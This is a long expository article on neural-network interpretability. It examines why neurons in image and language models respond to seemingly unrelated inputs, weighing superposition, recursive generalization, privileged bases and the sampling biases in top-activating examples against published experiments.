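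Cammarata proposes a different kind of cause, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection between them. A Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

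In recursive generalization, unlike in superposition, each step follows a real similarity, so the list of triggers reflects something the model has learned. But almost any two concepts can be connected in enough steps, and a researcher who knows that a neuron responds to rapeseed and broccoli can probably invent a route between them. The explanation therefore needs evidence of the intermediate steps, either that the neuron still responds to them or that researchers saw them appear during training.

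### The cat-and-car neuron again

The best-known evidence for arbitrary packing came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Cammarata helped publish that evidence in 2020 and now argues that he and his colleagues misread it.

One case is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons partly through feature visualization, a technique that adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximize a neuron's activation. InceptionV1 learned from many images of cats and dogs, so according to 高, the technique tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron is detecting something else. Cammarata's team constrained the technique to stay close to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what makes the neuron's value most negative. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Its value is positive for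 the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the V of water from a fireboat and the fronts of cars, and negative for round things, including balls and wheels.

If cats and cars share a neuron because of a common property, other things with that property should also activate it, and foxes and fireboats apparently do. This is the right kind of evidence, but "V shape" is a broad label. Huang and colleagues audited language neurons and found that an explanation can fit a neuron's strongest examples and still cover only half of what activates it. It would be useful to run the same check here and to count the V shapes that don't activate the neuron.

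The other case is a circuit, a group of neurons and the connections between them. In InceptionV1, a car detector feeds into a set of neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. The 2020 interpretation was that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons could decode. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network decodes that combination. In the new account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is as useful for recognising cars as dogs. The circuit would then no longer be an example of superposition, because superposition is of no use to a network that can't get the features back out. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this type.

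Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata then trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily readable. If the problem had been too few neurons, these improvements should not have helped. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of shortage. Cammarata thinks flaws in the architecture made the later layers "overflow", so a layer with enough neurons may still run out of room because of how information reaches it.

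Cammarata also tested a severe shortage of neurons by cutting one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the ten neurons. He reports that all ten were readable, whereas a simple reading of superposition implies that they should have become a jumble. He found that each neuron covered a wider category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

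The result is evidence against the idea that unrelated features start sharing neurons whenever a network runs out of neurons, but it is weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it. In the toy model, a shortage leads to sharing only when features are rare, and curves are common in photographs. A language model has to represent a very large number of rare things, such as the names of minor towns and software libraries, and superposition should be most useful for these. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a Newsroom America article (2026) on the debate. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

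### Where superposition has the best evidence

The strongest recent evidence for superposition in a trained language model concerns the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argued in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that if many components communicate through a narrow stream, some will affect each other by accident. How much one component's output affects another component, or a token's score, depends on the dot product of two vectors in the stream. There are far more pairs of components than the stream can keep separate, so some of these dot products will be large without serving any purpose.

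*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, contains a clear example. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of only 256 entries, and calculated how strongly each token directly raises the score of every possible next token. The strongest of these connections from the token "IN" goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Training had no reason to make this connection large, but couldn't set it separately because the same 256 numbers have to serve all the other pairs of tokens.

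The model still predicts well because other contributions outweigh the bad one. Given the start of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to "IN", it correctly predicts "E". No single path through the model scores "E" highest. The path through the MLP scores "ATION" highest and the one through attention scores "ely" highest, but all the paths give "E" a fairly high score. The researchers estimate that the "utions" connection has about a thousandth as much effect on the model's predictions as the most effective connections from "IN".

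This is good evidence of interference in the stream. The toy model also closely matches the stream, because its compressed vector *h* has no nonlinearity and so no neurons in the strict sense. The evidence doesn't settle what happens in the MLP's neurons. The Anthropic researchers assumed that these neurons were polysemantic and replaced them with learned features before studying the connections.

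Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream of a model that is using its full capacity, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that compression is needed much more in the stream, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worth it. She also cites a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into separately active parts and finds fewer such parts in the MLP than there are neurons. If she is right, a neuron that doesn't have several jobs could still respond weakly to unrelated texts, because its input weights pick up interference from the stream.

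Toy models of computation give her some support. Storing more features than there are dimensions is easier than using neurons to compute with all of them at once. Elhage and colleagues did get a small network to compute absolute values in superposition. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that its training targets accidentally mixed the inputs together, and that the model's advantage vanished once the researchers removed the mixing.

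Neurons' outputs also provide evidence. A neuron's output vector is fixed apart from its sign, so a neuron that wrote two unrelated concepts with the same sign would add both whenever either was needed. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arbitrary packing therefore seems uncommon in neurons' outputs, at least to the extent that their method can interpret an output vector. A neuron could still have a different job for each sign, and unrelated texts could still activate it because they need the same output, as with "John".

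### When neurons specialise

All of these accounts try to explain why neurons mix things. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) predicts when training should produce neurons that specialise instead. In networks with a single hidden layer, this should happen when the data fall into separate groups and each group follows its own rule.

In the main experiment, each input is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 groups. The first 25 numbers show which group the input belongs to. The next 25 contain one relevant number for each group, and the last ten are noise. An input from group 7, for example, has a value near 1 in position 7, and the correct answer depends only on the number in position 32. The network has to identify the group and apply the right rule to the right number, with no explicit information that the inputs are grouped.

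The researchers trained networks with 4,096 neurons and four types of nonlinearity. They called a neuron specialised if its input weights pointed almost entirely at the two positions belonging to one group. They measured what share of each specialised neuron's mean squared activity came from its own group. A neuron that responded equally to all the groups would score 4%. The results cover only the "active" neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance to the network.

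| Type of neuron | Active neurons | Specialised | Average activity from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 44% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44.3% | 95% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 57.7% | 67% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons counted as specialised, so training produces the pattern. The pattern is also useful. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, as the number of groups grows, a network of this kind can learn the task from far fewer examples than any method that looks for a single set of important directions shared by all the data.

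The table also shows that having plenty of neurons isn't enough to make them all specialise. Every row has roughly ten or more active neurons per group, yet between 22% and 84% of them are not specialised. Specialised weights don't guarantee a readable neuron either. In the GELU network, more than half of the activity of a typical specialised neuron comes from other groups. One likely reason is that the relevant number for group 7 also varies at random in inputs from the other 24 groups, so a neuron that reads it will respond to those inputs too. A gate can prevent this by keeping the neuron inactive unless the input belongs to the right group, and the ReGLU neurons respond most exclusively to their own groups, by a wide margin.

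Language has some structure like this. French text and Go code follow different rules and rarely occur in the same sentence, which may be why Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that look dedicated to each. But the groups in the experiment are well separated and share no rules, while most topics in ordinary text overlap. The theory explains how single-purpose neurons can arise in favourable conditions, but it doesn't predict how many a large language model should have.

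### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A list of the things that activate a neuron can't show why it has several jobs, because every explanation allows for a list of items that look unrelated. But the explanations predict different results when researchers change the model or train it again.

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | In a wider layer | After retraining from new random weights |
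|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Rare features that seldom occur together | Less sharing, with little reason for any once all features fit | Different partners |
| Features at an angle to the neurons | Any features | Mixing can continue | Different mixtures |
| Chance | Features that started near the same neuron | Less sharing, but some even with room to spare | Different partners |
| Recursive generalization | Things connected step by step | Broad neurons split into narrower ones | Perhaps different offshoots, but related ones |

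In Cammarata's image models, which cover a 300-fold range of sizes, a general car neuron splits into more specific ones as the networks grow. This matches the last row in one respect. The results from the Pythia models were less uniform.

The survey sets a stricter standard for demonstrating superposition. Researchers would have to specify a method for recovering features from a layer's activations, show that the features' directions are not at right angles, and recover more features than the layer has dimensions. They would also have to agree on what counts as one feature, because otherwise a researcher could pass the test by dividing "car" into enough kinds of car.

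Researchers can test recursive generalization by saving copies of a model throughout training and tracking individual neurons. Cammarata did this with the original InceptionV1 design, choosing the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they came to respond to things related to their earlier triggers. A blind test would be more convincing, because no one could invent the connections afterwards. Raters would see a neuron's early triggers and two sets of later triggers, one from that neuron and one from another, and would pick the set they thought came from the same neuron. If the later triggers were arbitrary, raters would be right about half the time. The sets would also have to be matched for shared words, because Ait Hou and Hwa point out that earlier studies of how polysemantic neurons arise never checked whether the triggers simply had a word in common.

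## Why is an arbitrary direction usually harder to read than a neuron?

A direction picked without a search is usually harder to read than a neuron. The architecture treats neurons differently from other directions, so training is somewhat more likely to align features with them. A space with thousands of dimensions also contains so many directions that nearly all of them are far from every feature's direction. Researchers have often found combinations of neurons that encode a single feature, but they had to search for them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives these findings as a reason for preferring directions to neurons.

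### Why neurons are special axes

A basis is a set of coordinate axes. A basis is privileged if the architecture treats it differently from other bases in a way that makes features more likely to line up with its axes. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer privileges the neuron basis because it acts on each neuron's value separately.

Suppose two neurons have inputs of 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. A rotation replaces any pair (a, b) with (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b). Rotating (3, −1) gives (3, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. But applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (2.4, 1.8). Because the order matters, a network can't rotate its neurons' inputs before ReLU and undo the rotation afterward without changing the result.

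Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that ReLU allows only changes of axes that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. They also tested this on a small image classifier by changing the axes of one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy when they reordered and rescaled the neurons than when they applied a random rotation. Gated neurons multiply their two inputs one neuron at a time, so their axes are special too.

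### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read it by taking dot products and write to it by adding vectors, and neither operation depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier toy model, the stream was (2, −1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gave a reading of 2.8. Applying the rotation above to the first two entries of both vectors turns the stream into (2.2, 0.4, 2) and the direction into (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The reading is still 2.8, although the stream's second entry has changed from −1 to 0.4.

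A whole transformer can also be rotated and still compute exactly the same function, under the conditions given in *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods. The same rotation must apply to the embeddings, to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and to the output matrix. The rescaling step before each layer must also be RMSNorm, a common type that divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change.

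Nothing in the architecture makes the entries of the stream more meaningful than any other directions. If someone finds that entry 300 responds to legal text, an equally good version of the model exists in which entry 300 responds to something else.

### The coordinates that stand out anyway

In practice, Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This is odd because, if the axes were arbitrary, each feature should be spread thinly over all of them.

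Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 entries. A typical layer had 20 to 60 entries that sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. The kurtosis of a stream vector's entries was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The extreme values are therefore specific to the axes in which the model was trained.

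These axes aren't necessary for the model to work. When the researchers rotated a trained model's weights, its prediction error barely changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream, and these performed as well as the original. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values moved from the stream's axes to the axes in which the layers computed. When each layer had its own rotation, the effect almost disappeared.

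They found evidence against the rescaling step and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, so they suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. Suppose the gradient for two weights, which indicates how to change them, is (4, 3). Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 4 to 3. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's own gradients, so its first step changes both weights by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step goes along the gradient. Unlike gradient descent, Adam therefore moves in a direction that depends on the choice of axes.

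*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this difference on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, but had no measurable effect on the result of gradient descent. The follow-up *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares the two methods in language models and attributes the alignment of features with the axes to Adam. It is less clear how Adam does this. Caples, who worked on the follow-up, notes that Adam collects statistics separately for each axis and that this "somehow" aligns the features.

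### Most directions have no concept

Many concepts have a direction in a model's activation space, but that doesn't mean most directions represent a concept. Similarly, most map coordinates aren't in a town, even though every town has coordinates. The imbalance is far greater in a model because it has so many directions.

The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be exactly at right angles to each other, though far more can be nearly so. If a random direction is written as a unit vector, the squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Since we could choose the axes so that any given feature lies along the first one, the random direction's dot product with that feature is also typically about 0.016 in size.

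Suppose we count two directions as nearly orthogonal if their dot product is between −0.1 and 0.1, or an angle of 84 to 96 degrees. A random direction fails this test against a given direction only about once in seven billion draws. Each direction we choose therefore rules out only about one seven-billionth of all directions, so we can choose at least seven billion that are all nearly orthogonal to one another.

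No one knows how many features a large model has, but we could use 34 million as a generous figure. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mentions a dictionary with that many entries, which Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. If 34 million features pointed in random directions in this space, the one closest to a new random direction would typically still be about 85 degrees away from it, with a dot product of only about 0.09.

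### Fifty active features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose 50 features are active on each token, each with strength 1, and their directions are unrelated. With the same numbers as before, each feature shifts the reading along a random direction by about 0.016, some up and some down. These shifts partly cancel, so their total typically varies by √50 × 0.016, or about 0.11.

No single feature has much effect on this total. In a corpus of 20 million tokens, the highest readings would be around 0.6, on tokens where most of the 50 contributions happen to be positive. Each of these tokens would owe its high reading to a largely different set of features. Someone looking for a common theme in the top-activating examples would probably find none, even if every feature involved is readable along its own direction.

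If the direction belongs to a feature, that feature contributes 1 whenever it is active. The other 49 add noise of only about 0.11, so the top examples are mostly ones where the feature is active.

A direction can also be a blend of several features. Adding five feature directions at right angles to each other gives a vector of length √5, which we divide by √5 to get back to length one. Each feature then contributes 1/√5, or about 0.45, when it is active. This is still four times the noise, so the top examples show five different themes, and tokens on which two of the features are active score higher still.

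| Direction | Received from each feature it points toward | Typical noise from the others | Top examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's own direction | 1 | 0.11 | One theme |
| Equal blend of five features | 0.45 | 0.11 | Five themes |
| Random | No such feature; about 0.016 from each active one | 0.11 in total | No clear theme |

The blend of five resembles a polysemantic neuron, like the earlier one that responds to four unrelated kinds of text. The blend's list is confusing, but a patient reader could sort it into groups. As a blend includes more features, each contributes less, and with about 80 features each contributes no more than the noise. A neuron that mixes a few features is therefore much easier to read than a random direction, which mixes a small amount of every feature.

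A neuron's nonlinearity can also remove small false signals, as in the pentagon example, while a projection keeps them all. If a neuron had the same input weights as the feature direction above and output zero for any reading below 0.5, noise alone would activate it on only two or three tokens in a million.

Real features vary in strength, and some often occur together. A feature ten times as strong as usual would contribute about 0.16 to a typical random direction, more than the usual total from all the other features. Random directions can therefore sometimes look readable, but many of them may then reflect the same few strong features.

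### Random directions in image models

An influential early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), suggested that random directions were no harder to read than neurons. The researchers used one network trained on handwritten digits and another, AlexNet, trained on photographs. They collected the images that most activated single neurons and the images whose activations had the highest projections onto random directions. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to have something in common. One random direction, for example, seemed to favour digits with an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. The researchers concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

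The images were judged by eye and not scored, and many digits fit a description such as "an upper straight stroke or a lower round one". Looking only at top examples also makes random directions look more coherent when few features are active at once. If each image had only one feature, no other features would add noise, so the feature with the largest dot product with the direction would supply every top example, however small that dot product was. Even a random direction would then look perfectly coherent. A picture of a single digit is closer to this case than a passage of text is, which may explain part of the result.

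In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim using images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures, colours and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its marked regions and the regions labelled with that concept was more than 4% of their combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the layer and repeated the measurement.

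The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, and the number fell as the rotation increased. Rotation made the individual coordinates harder to read but lost no information, because the next layer could undo it and classify images exactly as before. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation significantly reduced readability in both networks tested.

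The overlap threshold is lenient, and the test can't detect concepts missing from the labels. Both limitations apply equally before and after the rotation, so they don't explain the drop.

Godfrey and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinearity was responsible. In an ordinary ResNet-50, another image classifier, rotation again reduced the number of readable units. They trained a second version without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, and there rotation made no difference. In a third network, which also lacks a nonlinearity at that point, rotation slightly increased the number of readable units. We should expect these results if the nonlinearity makes neurons easier to read than other directions. Both networks without it also had far fewer readable units before rotation, so their original axes were already about as hard to read as random ones.

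### Five sets of directions in a language model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made a similar comparison in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model with a stream of 512 entries. They compared five sets of directions:

- the stream's own coordinate axes
- random directions
- principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
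- independent components, which are directions whose values look least like a bell curve
- directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary.

They scored 150 directions of each kind with OpenAI's method for neurons, using GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

The residual stream's axes were no more readable than random directions. This fits the rotation argument and suggests that the alignment Adam produces doesn't make a typical coordinate readable. The result is weaker evidence about the extreme coordinates, because they made up less than 5% of the entries in a typical layer of the model Elhage and colleagues studied.

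The learned directions scored much higher than all the others in early layers. By layer 4, independent components did about as well, and in the last layer the learned directions had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring method ignores. Even in an early layer, individual scores varied widely. The first five learned directions in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

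The small stream may also have made every direction harder to read. With 512 dimensions, 50 active features would produce noise of about 0.31, so even a perfect feature direction would have a signal only about three times the noise.

One of the learned directions is active almost only on apostrophes. The researchers compared it with the stream coordinate that responded most to an apostrophe in a test sentence. Many of the coordinate's highest values were also on apostrophes, but its middle and lower values were mostly on other tokens. Someone who looked only at the top examples might have given the direction and the coordinate the same label.

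Independent components did better than the other alternatives to the learned directions, and the worked example suggests why. The reading along a random direction is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The reading along a feature's own direction is high whenever the feature is active and only noise otherwise. If the feature is active on one token in 1,000, the kurtosis of its readings in the 4,096-dimensional example is about 9, compared with about 3 for a random direction. Searching for directions with unusually many extreme values is therefore a reasonable way to find features, but not a reliable one, since the correlation between kurtosis and readability among the learned directions was only about 0.2.

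Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI's search for explainable directions in GPT-2 XL started from random directions and had to improve them. Other researchers fit directions to labelled examples. Both methods can find good directions, but this doesn't mean an average direction is readable.

### Before and after the output weights

A recent comparison shows how much the choice of axes matters within a single MLP layer. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after reading "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to prefer "have" to "has". A circuit here is a set of coordinates that can maintain this preference when the researchers replace all other coordinates with their averages.

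They ran the test on the same layers twice, once with the neurons' activations and once with the entries of the vectors that the MLP layers add to the residual stream, which are computed by multiplying the activations by the output weights. In both cases, they estimated how much each coordinate contributed to the preference and added coordinates to the circuit in order, starting with the largest contribution.

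In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits made of output coordinates. The difference was about the same in Gemma-2-2B. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, so the neuron circuits weren't smaller because there were fewer neurons to choose from.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they form a privileged basis, while the output coordinates don't. This is plausible, because a neuron's output vector generally has nonzero values in nearly all 4,096 entries. If one neuron helps the model choose "have", its effect is a single number before the output weights and thousands of small numbers after them. A circuit of output coordinates needs a large share of those numbers to reproduce the effect. A few neurons also had much larger estimated contributions than the rest, whereas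 the estimates for output coordinates were closer together.

The result shows that relatively few neurons account for much of the model's choice of verb. It suggests that earlier comparisons based on output coordinates made neurons look worse than they are. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since each of its neurons could still respond to several unrelated things.

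## Why do the texts that most activate a neuron look unrelated?

A neuron's top-activating texts can look unrelated because the neuron responds to unrelated things. But these texts are also unrepresentative, since they show only the neuron's strongest activations in one corpus, and displays often highlight a single token in each. As a result, the neuron's responses can look either more or less varied than they usually are.

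### A neuron with three triggers

Suppose a neuron responds to legal text, HTTP requests and Korean, and stays near zero on everything else. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, one token in 1,000 is legal text, one in 10,000 belongs to an HTTP request and one in 100,000 is Korean. The rarer triggers have a stronger effect. The average activation is 4 for legal text, 5 for HTTP requests and 6 for Korean, and the values around each average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected numbers of tokens are then:

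| Activation | Legal text | HTTP requests | Korean | Share that is legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Above 4 | 5,000 | 841 | 98 | 84% |
| Above 6 | 228 | 159 | 50 | 52% |
| Above 8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8% |

A legal token must be at least four standard deviations above the average for legal tokens to reach 8, which happens about once in 32,000 legal tokens. A Korean token needs to be only two above the Korean average, which happens about once in 44 Korean tokens. So more Korean tokens than legal tokens reach 8, even though legal text is 100 times as common.

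A list of the top 16 tokens would typically contain about seven from Korean, six or seven from HTTP requests and two or three from legal text. OpenAI showed GPT-4 five excerpts for each neuron, and a list of that length would contain no legal text about 60% of the time.

More data would make the list more uniform but even less representative. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, about 14 of the top 16 tokens would be Korean and two would come from HTTP requests, while legal text would appear in only about one in ten such lists. The neuron would look like a fairly clean detector of Korean, although in a corpus of court rulings it would look like a clean detector of legal text.

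There is some evidence that activations behave roughly like this. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on labelled texts, such as news stories sorted into world, sports, business and technology. In Llama-3.2-3B, the values for each class roughly followed a bell curve. In the units that responded most strongly to some class, the classes had different averages and their values overlapped little. For one unit that they associate with technology, stories with activations near the average were about microchips. Those at the upper end were about subscription plans and phone purchases, and those at the lower end included one about marathon runners.

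These units were coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, not neurons in an MLP. The curves also had slightly more extreme values than a true bell curve, which would put more legal text at the top of the list in the example above. The assumptions therefore change the exact shares but not the general effect.

Haider and colleagues propose giving each concept its own range of activations, centred on the concept's average. If the range extends one standard deviation on each side, the range for Korean would be 5 to 7. This method works much better when the concepts are about equally common, as the four news classes are. But in the three-trigger neuron, about two thirds of the tokens with an activation of 6 would be legal text, and only 5% would be Korean.

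### One neuron in several corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that the corpus matters. BERT is a 2018 Google model that reads a whole sentence at once. The researchers represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer, taken at a special marker that precedes the sentence. They called each number a neuron, although these numbers too are coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP. Their 625,000 sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels.

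The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who saw only one of these lists could reasonably have concluded that the neuron had a single, clear meaning.

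To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top examples for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or 33 random directions, and another 29 sets contained random sentences. Annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences, and two people judged each set.

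| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions showed patterns just as often as neurons did.

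Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences on the same subject form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction will often come from one cluster at the edge of the corpus, so they will have something in common. The corpora also occupy different regions of the space, enough that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy, so each corpus has different clusters at its edges.

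If this is right, the top sentences in a list with a pattern should be about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. The researchers measured the overlap between these two sets of distances on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but both overlaps are small, so clustering may not be the whole explanation.

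Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places on the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared on the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a random direction's top examples had no common theme. That calculation assumed that features are equally strong and occur independently, but neither is true of real sentences, especially in a narrow corpus. It is less surprising that neurons did no better than random directions here, because these "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, like the residual stream axes that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

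Some of BERT's directions do keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 2% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one corpus don't hold in all the others.

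Even a direction with a consistent meaning can produce a list with no theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten concepts, so each of its top ten sentences might represent a different one. A list from such a direction could also pass their test by luck, because if each sentence is equally likely to represent any of the ten concepts, at least one concept will appear three or more times in about 60% of lists.

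### Different samples from the same corpus

Two samples from the same corpus can also give different results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature, and another scored the description in several ways, including OpenAI's method of predicting activations. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time.

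When only the random selection of activating texts changed, a feature's score from one selection barely predicted its score from the next. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on these scores, so the choice of texts mattered much more than the phrasing. Two similar corpora of general web text shared no more of their ten best-scoring features than expected by chance, which is fewer than one. Most of this variation was not visible in the average score over all features. In Pythia-160M, that average stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four corpora, even though the scores of individual features changed a great deal.

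These samples were small, at 320,000 tokens per corpus. In a sample that size, the three-trigger neuron would receive only about three Korean tokens. Larger samples might give steadier scores, but many published descriptions are also based on only a few texts.

### How readily people see patterns

Readers easily find themes in random sentences. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets, and a single annotator would have seen one in about a third of them on average. Some of these patterns were probably real, since some topics are common in a corpus and random sentences from it can easily share one. But the annotators also differed widely, with one recording 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

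Agreement between readers is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to show that a neuron has one meaning, because both annotators also saw patterns in most of the lists for random directions.

### Causes outside the highlighted token

Readers can also miss a pattern because of how a tool displays the texts. Most tools highlight the tokens with the highest activations, which draws attention to them. But in a model such as GPT-2 or Llama, a neuron's activation can depend on anything earlier in the text, and its purpose may be to help predict the next token, so the highlighted tokens may have nothing in common.

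This happened with the Titanic neuron. Cammarata reports that many of its apparently unrelated activations occur where "boat" is the next word, and that his team's tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a similar sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B. They found no simple description of the texts that activate it, but it makes the model produce words related to reputation and is active where such words are likely to come next.

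An excerpt can also be too short to show what activates a neuron. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer model 32 tokens at a time and expected it to miss features that depend on longer passages. For example, a feature might become active when a certain character appears in a story and stay active from then on. If the excerpts never included that character, the feature would seem to respond to arbitrary words.

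A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the texts at each extreme may make sense as a group. Sorting texts by the size of the activation and ignoring its sign mixes the two groups. Keeping only positive activations avoids the mixture but leaves out the negative group. Shone and Dunlap note that the "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

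Weak activations also tend to be less closely related to a neuron's main subject than strong ones. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. A reader who saw only these weaker examples might not guess what connects them.

### Sampling from the whole range

One remedy is to include examples of every activation strength. For more than 500 sparse autoencoder features, Paulo and colleagues ranked the texts that activated each feature by strength and split them into ten equal groups. They compared three ways of choosing 40 examples for a language model to describe: the top examples, a random selection of activating texts, or an equal number from each group. They tested each description on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each group, and 100 that didn't.

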